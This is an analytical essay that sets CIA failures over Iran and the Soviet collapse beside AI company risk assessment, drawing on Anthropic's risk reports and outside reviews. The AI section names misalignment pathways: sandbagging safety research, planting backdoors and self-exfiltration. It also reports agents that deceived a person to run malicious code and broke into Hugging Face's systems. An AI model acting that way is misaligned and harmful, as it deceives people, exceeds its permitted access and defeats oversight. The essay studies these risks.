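# What intelligence failures teach about threat assessment in AI companies

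## What is an intelligence failure, and what do an AI company's risk assessors do?

An intelligence failure is a wrong or late judgment by an intelligence service about something that mattered to its government. The standard American examples are the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 (though people still dispute how badly the CIA did) and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each led to inquiries, which produced terms for the ways capable people with access to secrets misjudge a situation.

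AI companies now employ risk assessors to do similar work. These assessors judge whether their company's own models could cause severe harm, and write reports for its leaders and, with parts redacted, for the public. The models change fast, can be observed only in part, and may behave differently when they detect a test. Intelligence analysts face many of the same difficulties, but it takes some knowledge of both jobs to judge whether risk assessors are therefore prone to the same mistakes.

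### How reports become a judgment

Intelligence work runs in stages. Collection is the gathering of raw material, such as embassy cables, agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite pictures. In analysis, people at headquarters read this material and try to work out what it means. On large questions they produce an estimate, a considered judgment of where things stand and where they are heading. Their work goes to a reader, usually an official with a decision to make and not much time.

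Devlin and Jervis's *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (1979), an internal review of the CIA's work on Iran, gives a good inside view of these stages. The agency's analytic arm, then called the National Foreign Assessment Center, turned much of its field reporting into short items for a daily publication. A political item had to be based on a new report, and analysts normally had to agree on it with their counterparts at the State Department and the Pentagon before it ran. Devlin and Jervis thought this was a sound way to follow a fast-moving story, as long as the premises behind the coverage were right. The natural place to check those premises was the slower National Intelligence Estimate, in which the US intelligence agencies agree on a formal judgment about a large question. The estimate on Iran was still a draft when events made it irrelevant.

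### Three meanings of "failure"

Devlin and Jervis open their summary by distinguishing three senses of "failure". People who argue about intelligence failures often have different senses in mind.

In the plainest sense, an intelligence failure means that analysts did not foresee what happened. In a second sense, it means that signs of trouble were available, but nobody recognised them or passed on a warning. In a third, it means that analysts ignored or misread the information they had to a degree that their readers could fairly expect them to avoid. On Iran, the two reviewers found a failure in the first two senses and wrote that there was no short answer on the third.

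Surprise alone is weak evidence of an intelligence failure, since some events would surprise anyone. Missed signs are stronger evidence, but they are much easier to spot once the outcome is known. The fairest test is the quality of the analysis, because a reviewer can judge it on the evidence available at the time and can find it poor even when the conclusion was right. Devlin and Jervis were careful not to argue from the outcome. They wrote that the dominant view is usually correct, or at least closer to the truth than many of the alternatives, so the case for considering alternatives cannot rest on the dominant view of Iran having been wrong.

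Workmanship is also the most useful sense of "intelligence failure" for AI companies at present. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the companies' reports cover, so nobody can accuse the assessors of failing to foresee one. Outsiders can still ask whether the assessors handled the evidence as well as their readers have a right to expect.

Some explanations for intelligence failure are common enough to have names. Mirror-imaging is assuming that the party under study sees the world and reasons as the analyst does. An analyst who would never start a war at bad odds may conclude that a foreign leader won't either. Stovepiping is when information moves up and down inside separate units but not across them, so nobody sees all of it. Devlin and Jervis found something close to this within the CIA, where political and economic analysts rarely discussed Iran with each other in depth.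 Politicisation is bending an assessment towards what its readers or the analyst's employer want. It can happen without an order from above, because analysts who know which conclusion is welcome may censor themselves.

Of the three American cases, two were collapses of governments, in Iran and the Soviet Union, and the third, 9/11, was an attack. An intelligence service can in principle find the people who know the plan for an attack, but a collapse may have no plan behind it. Devlin and Jervis begin their review with a remark the Shah of Iran made in May 1978: "Either we are doing something wrong or else the protesters are all crazy." He did not know which it was, so no spy could have learned it from him. Inquiries group the cases anyway, for two reasons. Each was a strategic surprise, meaning a major event for which the government was unprepared. Inquiries also examine the service's own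 work, which goes through the same stages whether the subject is a plot or a revolution.

### What the assessors write

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the assessors' work comes out in two main forms. A system card accompanies a model's release and sets out what the company found when it tested that model. In its card for a model called Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic went through the evaluations it had run before deployment, put the risk from misalignment at low, and judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research. (Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend and would not approve.)

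Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out what the report must contain in the version that took effect in July. The assessors must state their threat models, which describe how a harm could happen, who would cause it, and by what steps. They must also give evidence of what the AI models can do and how they behave, describe the protections in place, and estimate the remaining risk. The company must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers certain models that run only inside the company, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

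The risk report is a new kind of document. Anthropic sent its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) for comment to an internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the current policy. Its first threat model was still called "sabotage", but by August the name had changed to "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

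Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. Its three threat models are misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Under misalignment, Anthropic names eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model holding back effort on safety research, leaving backdoors in code for a later model to use, and copying itself out of the company's control. The company then makes eight claims to argue that the risk is low, beginning with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threat models. As thezvi understands it, Anthropic left them out because a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own.

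This report covers both kinds of surprise. A model with a hidden aim would be something like a plot, with a secret to uncover. Predicting how fast AI research will move once models do most of it is more like predicting the fate of the Shah's government before it fell, because nobody has the answer yet.

### Where the lines are

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a company, beyond which a model calls for stronger protections. Anthropic has four, and the one for automated research is an example of exact wording. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as would be expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help, provided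 that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

Applying such a line still takes judgment. The most capable system in the August report is Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic rates somewhat above Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register gains in ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

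The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic holds that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. thezvi no longer takes thresholds literally, and expects the company to rewrite or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not.

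### Who reviews the work, and what depends on it

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report.

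In one of the reviews, a section of the August report, Claude comments on the misalignment assessment of Claude models. This review has no obvious counterpart in intelligence work. By thezvi's account, Claude raised a fair worry that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure may end up training its models towards those tests.

Outsiders have a smaller role. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits material that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for one, though thezvi and The Next Web both noted that it had not. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on terms that let Anthropic veto publication.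 METR's review of the research section followed in November.

The company's decisions about whether to keep developing a model, use it internally, or sell it depend on these assessments, though less closely than they used to. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also isn't always clear that an assessment drove a decision. As of August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and thezvi could think of several good reasons for that, including that the company may have specialised the model for internal tasks.

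OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. In August 2026, for example, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework extends them to harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report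 (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment of the misalignment risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

### Who has made the comparison

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article published in the Oman Observer on 25 August, explicitly makes the comparison with 9/11. The author mentions leading the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, which points to Jen Easterly, its director in those years. Easterly had already written about government review of new models in a June New York Times article, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (2026).

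The title of the August article alludes to George Tenet, the CIA director in 2001, who described that summer's warning systems as "blinking red". The article compares two recent incidents to those warnings. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to deceive a human into running it. In the other, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. The article proposes a weekly council of company experts and security officials, which would identify the most dangerous plausible reading of the signals and report it to one accountable official in the White House.

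The incidents are real and the council may well be a good idea, but the historical argument is weaker than it looks. Its other examples are the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, all cases in which the disaster happened. It leaves out warnings that came to nothing, so a reader cannot tell how often warnings are followed by disaster. The author concedes that not every warning deserves drastic action, and that old signals look unmistakable only in hindsight.

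At least one other writer has borrowed intelligence analysts' methods as well as the lessons of their failures. A traditional threat assessment weighs what an adversary can do against what it intends. A model's intentions are hard to establish and may not be settled at all, so the writer proposes that assessors rely mainly on capability, treat benchmark scores as warning signals, and use the analysts' structured techniques to expose hidden assumptions. One such assumption is that today's models are still far enough from dangerous ones for oversight to catch up. The writer reports no trial of the techniques on AI and assumes that they served intelligence analysts well.

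## Why did American intelligence miss the Iranian revolution?

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi became Shah of Iran in 1941. The United States helped keep him in power through a coup in 1953, and by the 1970s Iran was a major American ally that hosted secret listening posts for monitoring Soviet missile tests. In January 1979, after a year of mass protests, the Shah left the country. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had been exiled in 1964, came to power on 11 February.

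On 11 November 1978, President Carter wrote to his senior advisers to complain about the intelligence he was getting. According to *Policy Perception and Misperception*, the letter implied that intelligence was at fault and policy was not. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's National Foreign Assessment Center, had a more personal reason to want an explanation. A few weeks before the unrest drove the Shah to install a military government, Bowie had told Congress that it seemed to be easing. He asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist consulting for the agency, to find out what had gone wrong.

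Jervis's partner on the review was John Devlin, a senior analyst close to retirement. Devlin was not entirely detached, since he was a close friend of the lead Iran analyst and accepted some responsibility for a weakness in one of the papers under review. But Jervis (2011), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, says that he wrote nearly all of the text himself and gave Bowie no progress reports, because he feared that people would see the result as a whitewash. The book reprints most of the review and adds things he had left out. In a December 2025 book review, the CIA (2025) still ranked it as the best publicly available work on the case.

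### What the analysts wrote, and when

In November 1977, shortly before the Shah's visit to Washington, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* said that he was 58 and in good health, and had an excellent chance of ruling well into the next decade. The Americans did not know that he had cancer.

The protests that ended the Shah's rule began in January 1978 in the holy city of Qom, where police fired into a crowd. Mourners marched forty days later, more people died, and the cycle repeated through the spring. In June people marked the fortieth day peacefully by staying at home, and the *Daily* carried nothing on the unrest from the middle of that month until August. By then the violence had returned, and that month some 400 people died in a cinema fire in Abadan, for which many Iranians blamed the government.

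In late August 1978, the CIA issued *Iran After the Shah*, a long paper about whether power would pass smoothly to a successor. The CIA had finished it in early summer. But its preface said that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". The press quoted this judgment widely and wrongly attributed it to the National Intelligence Estimate. As far as Devlin and Jervis could tell, nobody at any level had asked whether late August was a good time to release the paper.

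The agencies had been working on the real National Intelligence Estimate since early 1978, though not because anyone was alarmed. The draft of 6 September said that the government could use as much force as it needed, and that the chance of the riots growing out of control was "relatively small". Two days later the Shah put Tehran and eleven other cities under martial law, and troops killed many demonstrators in the capital.

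Devlin and Jervis compared this draft with the one from July to see what all the work had achieved. In one paragraph of the July draft, "all" significant elements of the power structure supported the Shah, "sometimes" without great enthusiasm. In this draft, "all" had become "most" and "sometimes" had become "often". A reader would have needed both drafts side by side to notice. Neither draft contained an analysis of who supported the Shah and how strongly.

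The State Department's analysts, in its Bureau of Intelligence and Research, were more worried. In a footnote they proposed on 11 September, they doubted that the Shah could suppress urban violence without using a lot of force, which they thought might enlarge the opposition and test the army's loyalty. The next day they asked for a separate paper on the near term. Bowie's centre took a week to agree, and the State Department took another ten days to write a draft. By 29 September, when the draft was ready, the streets had been fairly quiet for three weeks. The drafters concluded that the Shah no longer seemed to be in immediate danger, though they had considerable doubt that he could stay in power for the next 18 to 24 months. He fell from power less than four months later.

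Even this paper went no further, on the grounds that its time frame was too short. Officials wanted a new estimate covering both the near and the longer term. They had a draft by the end of October, but by then it was too late to matter. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) describes a draft estimate that was pessimistic about the Shah's chances and included the possibility that the dynasty might fall within months unless he made major concessions. That description is hard to reconcile with the wording of 6 September, so the draft is probably one of the later versions.

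Strikes spread to the oil fields in October and cut production to about a quarter of normal by the end of the month. Until the middle of October, almost everyone inside the government had expected the Shah to survive, but by early November nearly all of them thought he was in very serious trouble. On 9 November, three days after the Shah appointed the military government, the CIA wrote that by waiting so long to act decisively, he had substantially reduced his chance of saving the dynasty.

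### Beliefs that only a crisis could disprove

American analysts missed the revolution because they read the cables already believing that the Shah would use force if matters became serious and that the opposition would split. Devlin and Jervis found no instance in which analysts overlooked a substantial body of information, and on the whole the analysts' political reporting was gloomier than the embassy's.

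The first belief, that the Shah would crush any serious threat, was reasonable. The army was loyal, and he had used it to crush religious protests in 1963. But this belief led analysts to take his restraint as a sign that he had things under control. If he did little about a large protest, an analyst could conclude that it wasn't serious enough to need crushing. If he held back again during a larger protest a month later, the same explanation still worked. It could even seem better supported, since a ruler expected to crush any real threat had now held back twice.

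The belief that the Shah would use force if he had to could be disproved only by unrest so severe that he plainly had to and still did not. By then his regime would be close to collapse, so the disproof would come too late to be useful. This is the finding most worth testing on AI companies, since a company can just as easily assume that it would notice a danger and stop in time.

The circular reasoning was easy to maintain because nobody said how much unrest counted as "serious". In December 1977, the embassy had no doubt that the authorities would use force to restore order if student protests continued. It said much the same after riots in Tabriz in February 1978, and again in August, when it expected the Shah to use "the iron fist and not the velvet glove" if order required it. Each time, the protests had grown, and so had the level of unrest at which he was expected to act. Nobody pointed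 out that the same forecast had already been made about much milder unrest.

The expectation that the opposition would split was also hard to disprove, because a united opposition might still fall out later. The opposition ran from secular liberals to clerics, and the Shah hoped to separate moderate religious leaders from Khomeini. In a cable on 17 August, the embassy judged that the moderates might be satisfied if the Shah replaced his prime minister and some of the cabinet and ran a serious campaign against corruption. Within weeks a new prime minister had gone much further, and the moderates still wouldn't settle. This was about as close as events could come to disproving the belief before the Shah fell, but nobody went back to compare them with the August cable.

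There were also reports that the moderates could not risk a split with Khomeini even if they wanted one. The same August cable said that men like Ayatollah Shariat-Madari, the best known of them, did not feel able to oppose Khomeini openly. Shia clerics depend on their followers for their standing, and moderation was not attracting followers. The analysts never included this cable in their finished reports. They did pass on some similar later reports, but did not explain how a deal was possible if those reports were true.

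The two beliefs were also in tension. Using force would probably have driven the Shah's opponents together, but if he held off in the hope that they would fall out, any later crackdown would have to be harsher. An analyst who relied on both beliefs was counting on the Shah to choose between waiting and cracking down at the right moment.

Devlin and Jervis argue that a belief that is hard to disprove needs special handling, even though it may be true. The analysts should have searched the available evidence harder, held the belief with less confidence, and warned their readers that evidence against it would come very late. It would also have helped to write down in advance how large a protest would have to be before the Shah cracked down. Somebody might then have noticed when a protest of that size passed without a crackdown. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review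 of Jervis's book, is harsher and calls the crackdown a worthless metric. That seems too strong, because the crackdown could have been quite a good metric if the analysts had stated the level of unrest at which they expected it.

Those who changed their minds in October did so for different reasons. Some analysts saw from the strikes that soldiers could scatter a crowd but could not produce oil. Others decided that the Shah lacked the will to act. The CIA's senior officer for the region recalled a State Department official telling him that the Shah was a coward who had run away in 1953. Once he accepted this, he stopped expecting the Shah to survive. Devlin and Jervis thought the remark was pithy but probably inaccurate, and attributed the Shah's behaviour to a lack of self-confidence.

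### What they misread about the Shah and Khomeini

Jervis's book lists four major errors. The first is the reliance on beliefs that were so hard to disprove, and the second concerns the Shah's character. Nearly everyone who dealt with him in the 1970s saw a decisive and even arrogant man. CIA assessments from the 1950s and 1960s had described him as hesitant, but the analysts did not go back to them. They also had current evidence from the American ambassador, William Sullivan, who found the Shah tired, depressed and almost listless in May 1978 and compared him to Hamlet in September. The analysts reported these moods but did not ask what they meant for the crackdown that everybody was counting on.

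Jervis later came to think that the Shah's cancer also mattered. The Shah wanted his son to succeed him, and a massacre would have left the son dependent on the generals. On this view, the Shah gambled on reform because force could save his own rule but not his son's. This explanation is plausible, but Jervis reached it with hindsight, and the analysts in 1978 did not know about the cancer.

The third error was about religion. The CIA's senior political analyst on Iran knew the country's language and culture well, took the clergy seriously, and had spent years asking for more information about them. But the finished reports explained Khomeini's appeal almost entirely as a reaction against modernisation, which implied that students and the middle class would never follow him. Khomeini, however, directed much of his criticism at the way the Shah was modernising the country, which had made a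 few people very rich while inflation hurt the poor. Many people who did not want to live under clerics could agree with that criticism, and they had few other movements to join because the Shah had suppressed most other forms of opposition.

Fourth, the analysts missed the force of Iranian nationalism. They associated anti-American feeling with terrorism and were reassured that few people were attacking Americans. But Iranians were directing the feeling at the Shah, whom they saw as an American puppet. Officials in Washington knew how little control they had over him, so they found it hard to imagine anyone believing this. Khomeini made the accusation repeatedly in sermons that circulated in Iran on cassette. The Americans obtained and transcribed only one of the tapes, although the senior analyst had told the CIA's Tehran station where in the bazaar to look for them.

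### Four analysts and a daily deadline

The CIA had two political analysts and two economic analysts working on Iran. Neither the State Department's intelligence bureau nor the Pentagon's had an expert on Iranian politics. Jervis was surprised that coverage was so thin, and that this was normal for most countries outside the Soviet Union and China.

Analyzing politics separately from economics weakened the CIA's assessment of Iran. In mid-1977 the Iranian government deliberately slowed an overheated economy, which put people out of work. Merchants in the bazaars were losing ground to newcomers with connections at court. The economists recorded the slowdown, but nobody at the CIA assessed what it might do to the Shah's support.

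Analysts spent much of their time on the daily publication, which most political analysts considered their most important outlet after the President's own brief. It suited news better than argument. An article of 14 September on the Shah's prospects covered his mood, the army's loyalty and the state of the opposition in paragraphs of two or three sentences. On 9 August, a CIA analyst had ended a memo by suggesting that the coming year could be a turning point in Iranian history like 1906, 1941 or 1953, and comparing the Shah to Sinbad, who let the genie out of the bottle. The *Daily* ran a shortened version the next day without those two sentences.

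The analysts also had slower outlets. Between September 1977 and October 1978 they published 23 articles on Iranian domestic politics in specialist periodicals and wrote eight memos. In that time nobody wrote a paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown, or one on whether the Shah would crack down. Devlin and Jervis blamed managers more than analysts for this, because analysts busy with each day's cables are badly placed to decide that they should be doing something else.

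No one seriously criticised the analysts' work, either. Several layers of managers approved each item, but Devlin and Jervis saw little sign that they probed the arguments. Colleagues deferred to the senior analyst because he knew so much. Other departments praised his long papers but made almost no substantive comments. Contributors to the estimate should have had to argue over it, but their sections were mostly just clipped together, and they told the reviewers that they had learned little from it. As the CIA's senior officer for the region grew more pessimistic in October, he lost faith in the analysts' judgment and stopped discussing Iran with them fully, so they never had to answer his doubts.

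The CIA's political analysts also had little contact with outsiders. They rarely spoke to Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk and was probably the most pessimistic official in the government. Most of their calls to the department went over open telephone lines, so they had to be careful what they said. In late October the State Department held a meeting with academic experts, and several CIA analysts who attended were struck by how gloomy the academics were.

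Jervis read the reports on Iran's internal politics and found that almost none had come from SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, which collected a great deal on the protests but did not share it. So the CIA was short of information rather than misled by SAVAK. A popular explanation for the failure is that the CIA avoided the Shah's opponents so as not to offend him, and relied on SAVAK to tell it what was going on. Bowie also thought that reliance on SAVAK was part of the problem. But one SAVAK opinion that did reach the CIA, in October, was that the moderate clerics could not make a deal that Khomeini would condemn, and this was more accurate than what the embassy was reporting at the time.

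American officials had few contacts with the opposition, though Jervis doubts that the Shah's sensitivities were the main reason. Hardly any Americans in Iran spoke good Farsi, and those who met opponents of the regime mostly met westernised liberals, who did not understand the crowds either. Washington gave intelligence collection on Iranian politics a low priority because it believed the country was stable, so it received little information that could challenge that belief. Devlin and Jervis concluded that millions of Iranians had hated the Shah, but they found the word "hate" only once in the official documents, in a report about one ayatollah's feelings towards another.

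### The contradiction nobody pointed out

The analysts expected the Shah to use force against the protesters, though they knew that their own government was pressing him to use as little as possible. The United States had been urging restraint and liberalisation since late 1977, and it pressed hardest in late October 1978, when little time was left for a crackdown. This should have made the analysts less sure that a crackdown would come, especially as the Shah believed that nothing important happened in Iran without American involvement and might have taken the advice as a sign that Washington was deserting him.

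CIA analysts do not comment on American policy, so they did not raise the contradiction. The rule is reasonable, since officials don't want the people who supply their information to second-guess their decisions. But it causes trouble whenever the foreign leader under study is reacting to what the United States does. When Jervis asked the analysts about the contradiction, they were startled and said they had not even noticed it, evidently because they had absorbed the rule so well.

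Jervis had several pages on this contradiction in his first draft and cut most of them, because he expected the review to leak and did not want to give Carter's critics more material. The fullest official account of the failure therefore played down one of its causes for political reasons, which we know only because Jervis said so thirty years later.

*The View from Somewhere* proposes that intelligence estimates should start from the policy of the government they serve. It argues that on Iran, such estimates could have shown how American policy was shaping the Shah's feeble response, and could have warned of the critical decisions while Washington still had influence. Jervis doubts that American advice determined what the Shah did, and thinks that by November Washington had almost nothing left to try. But he regrets that nobody had a frank discussion in the spring and summer, when there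 were more options.

Devlin and Jervis found no evidence that the analysts shaded their judgments to suit American policy. If policy had been driving the analysis, the State Department's analysts, who were closest to it, should have been the most optimistic, but they were less optimistic than the CIA's. Journalists, who had no stake in the Shah, should also have been much gloomier than the government, and they were not.

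The CIA asked a former regional officer and three members of its Senior Review Panel to comment on Jervis's review, and they thought policy had influenced the estimates more than he had concluded. Jervis concedes that they may be right, since policy can influence estimates without anyone noticing. The analysts generally agreed with U.S. policy, and people who thought the Shah was good for Iran also tended to think he was strong. Most of those who predicted his fall disliked him, so their warnings were easy to dismiss as wishful thinking.

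The panel also wanted more on the failings of the embassy and the CIA station in Tehran, which Bowie had told Jervis to leave largely alone. William Leonhart, a former ambassador on the panel, objected that Jervis criticised the managers without documenting what they had done. Jervis accepts this, because he worked mostly from written records and the managers had left few comments in them. The finding about managers is therefore weaker than the one about the two beliefs, which anyone can check against the analysts' own words.

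### Could anyone have done better?

In 1979, the House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence November 1978* blamed policymakers as well as the intelligence agencies, and gave more weight to the warnings that had appeared. The State Department's *Morning Summary* had noted growing restiveness on 14 January 1978, and two weeks later it described the Shah's Islamic opponents as being in their strongest position since 1963. By 11 May, the CIA's *Daily* was reporting little room for compromise.

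These items are some evidence against the claim that the government saw nothing. But that spring the *Morning Summary* warned, among other things, that continued unrest would lead to a crackdown, so someone who wrote an alarming item could still expect a crackdown, and that expectation kept everyone else calm.

Byrne, who surveyed the declassified records for the National Security Archive, is closer to the committee's view. He calls the record mixed and points to useful embassy reporting on the religious opposition, some of it sent in low-priority formats that senior officials seldom saw. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) used computers to analyze State Department cables as a whole, including their volume and tone. They found that officials in Iran reported the protests but were slow to stress how severe the situation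 was. Even a senior official who had read every cable might therefore not have been alarmed, so the low-priority formats cannot fully explain the failure.

People outside the American government did no better. Most journalists described the rise and fall of the unrest with no more insight than the embassy. Academic experts knew more about the hostility to the Shah, but many expected a liberal middle class to lead the opposition. Jervis knew of no other government that was deeply alarmed much before November. He heard that the Israelis had given early warnings, but could not confirm it. When Precht gave British officials a bleak forecast in October, both they and his own superiors thought he was badly mistaken.

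Devlin and Jervis knew of no other recent case in which unarmed crowds had kept returning to face gunfire and had brought down a ruler whose army was intact (whether anyone can predict revolutions at all is a larger dispute). They thought the analysts, with the information available, were unlikely to have seen how dangerous the situation was much before September. Better methods would have improved the odds of seeing it before November, but would not have guaranteed it.

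They also don't hold up those who were right as models. The pessimists and optimists differed mostly because of opinions of the Shah they had formed years earlier, and the pessimists had probably been wrong about him before. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, even the National Intelligence Estimates said he probably could not survive.

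## Did the CIA miss the Soviet collapse?

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and took over an economy that had been slowing for years. His reforms weakened the Communist Party's hold on the country but did not end the shortages in the shops. In the autumn of 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and some of the Soviet Union's fifteen republics were soon demanding independence. In August 1991 hardliners in the party, the army and the KGB tried to seize power, days before a treaty would have given the republics more authority. The coup collapsed and left Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, stronger than Gorbachev, and by 31 December the Soviet Union no longer existed.

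The declassified documents indicate that American intelligence saw the Soviet decline early, recognised rather late that the system might collapse, and never worked out when it would. Many Americans believe that the CIA missed both the decline and the collapse, and people still dispute whether there was an intelligence failure. On Iran, by contrast, even the agency's own reviewers found one.

### The charge

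Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York was the most influential critic. In 1992 he said the CIA had failed at its "single, overriding defining mission", by which he meant keeping track of where the Soviet Union was heading. *The CIA Vindicated*, a 1995 article by Berkowitz and Richelson in *The National Interest*, lists this remark first among similar ones and argues that all of them were wrong.

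Moynihan relied mainly on Stansfield Turner, who had run the CIA from 1977 to 1981. In a 1991 article, Turner deplored "the enormity of this failure to forecast the magnitude of the Soviet crisis". He wrote that he had never heard a suggestion from the CIA, or from the intelligence arms of the State and Defense departments, that many Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. If a few analysts had foreseen more, he added, the bureaucracy had filtered out their ideas, and the "corporate view" that reached the president had "missed by a mile".

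Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, traced Senator Moynihan's later uses of this passage. Moynihan cited it at a confirmation hearing, in the report of a commission he chaired, in a book, on television and in a commencement speech at Harvard. When he introduced a bill to abolish the CIA in January 1995, the passage was the only evidence he offered on the Soviet collapse. Berkowitz could not find any instance of Moynihan quoting an actual intelligence document.

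Turner's 1991 testimony ought to count for a lot, but it doesn't fit what he told Congress when he ran the CIA. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* reprints extracts from Turner's yearly appearances before the Joint Economic Committee. In 1979 Turner said a continued decline in Soviet growth was inevitable through most of the 1980s. In 1980 he said the picture might look so dismal by the mid-1980s that a new leadership would agree on structural reforms. At each of the four hearings from 1977 to 1980, the CIA also said Soviet leaders knew they had a problem. Still, slowing growth is a much milder diagnosis than a broken system, and Turner's complaint in 1991 was partly about the scale of the crisis.

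Douglas MacEachin was not a neutral judge either. He ran the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis from 1984 to March 1989 and later headed all of the agency's analysis. He was still a CIA officer in 1996, when the agency published his defence, and he admits that most participants in the work believe they got most of it right. Bruce Berkowitz also began his career at the CIA. Their advantage over the critics is that they quote documents, so readers can check their claims about what the analysts wrote.

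### How big was the Soviet economy?

The critics have a stronger case against the CIA's numbers. In March 1989 CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet economy had once reached nearly 60 per cent of the size of the American one. They got this figure by taking the geometric mean of two comparisons of the countries' output, one at dollar prices and one at rouble prices.

The dollar and rouble comparisons differ because each country makes a lot of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger at the other country's prices. As an invented example, suppose the Soviet economy was 72 per cent of the size of the American one in dollars and 46 per cent in roubles. The geometric mean would be the square root of 0.72 × 0.46, or about 58 per cent. The actual gap between the two comparisons was also more than 25 percentage points, and readers given a single figure could not see it. MacEachin concedes that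 the CIA almost certainly also failed to allow fully for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

He asks whether "about 50 per cent" or "two-fifths" would have changed the message, since the rest of the paper likened the Soviet economy to that of a less developed country. It probably would not have changed the message about living standards, but the size of an economy also affects how heavy a burden it can carry. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988), a National Intelligence Estimate, put the defence sector's share of Soviet output at 15 to 17 per cent by the mid-1980s. If the economy was smaller than the agencies thought, the same army was a heavier burden, and the country was closer to its limits.

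The growth figures are open to a similar objection. The CIA calculated that the economy grew by slightly less than 2 per cent a year in the early 1980s, but Berkowitz accepts that real growth was close to zero. The economist Anders Åslund argued that if the CIA had been right, Gorbachev's urgency would have made no sense. MacEachin answers that gross national product counts whatever a country produces, including weapons and goods that nobody buys, so it can rise while people get poorer. That is true, but it is also a reason not to rely on the growth figures. Berkowitz and Richelson think that by trying to distinguish 2.0 per cent growth from 2.5, the agency was seeking false precision and weakening its message.

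The most embarrassing figure was in the CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987, which put West Germany's output per head $100 below East Germany's. One division had converted East German output into dollars by comparing what money could buy in each country, while another had converted West German output at the market exchange rate. A different CIA handbook, which used one method for both, put West Germany 32 per cent ahead for the same year. The error is therefore poor evidence of what the analysts believed, though evidently nobody had compared the two entries.

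In 1991 the House Intelligence Committee asked a panel of economists from outside the government to review this work. The panel criticised the CIA's methods, especially its comparison of the Soviet and American economies. But it also found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the agency's annual public reports since 1975 could think the CIA had described the Soviet economy as booming. This is better evidence than MacEachin's opinion, because the panel was not evaluating its own work.

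### Seeing the decline

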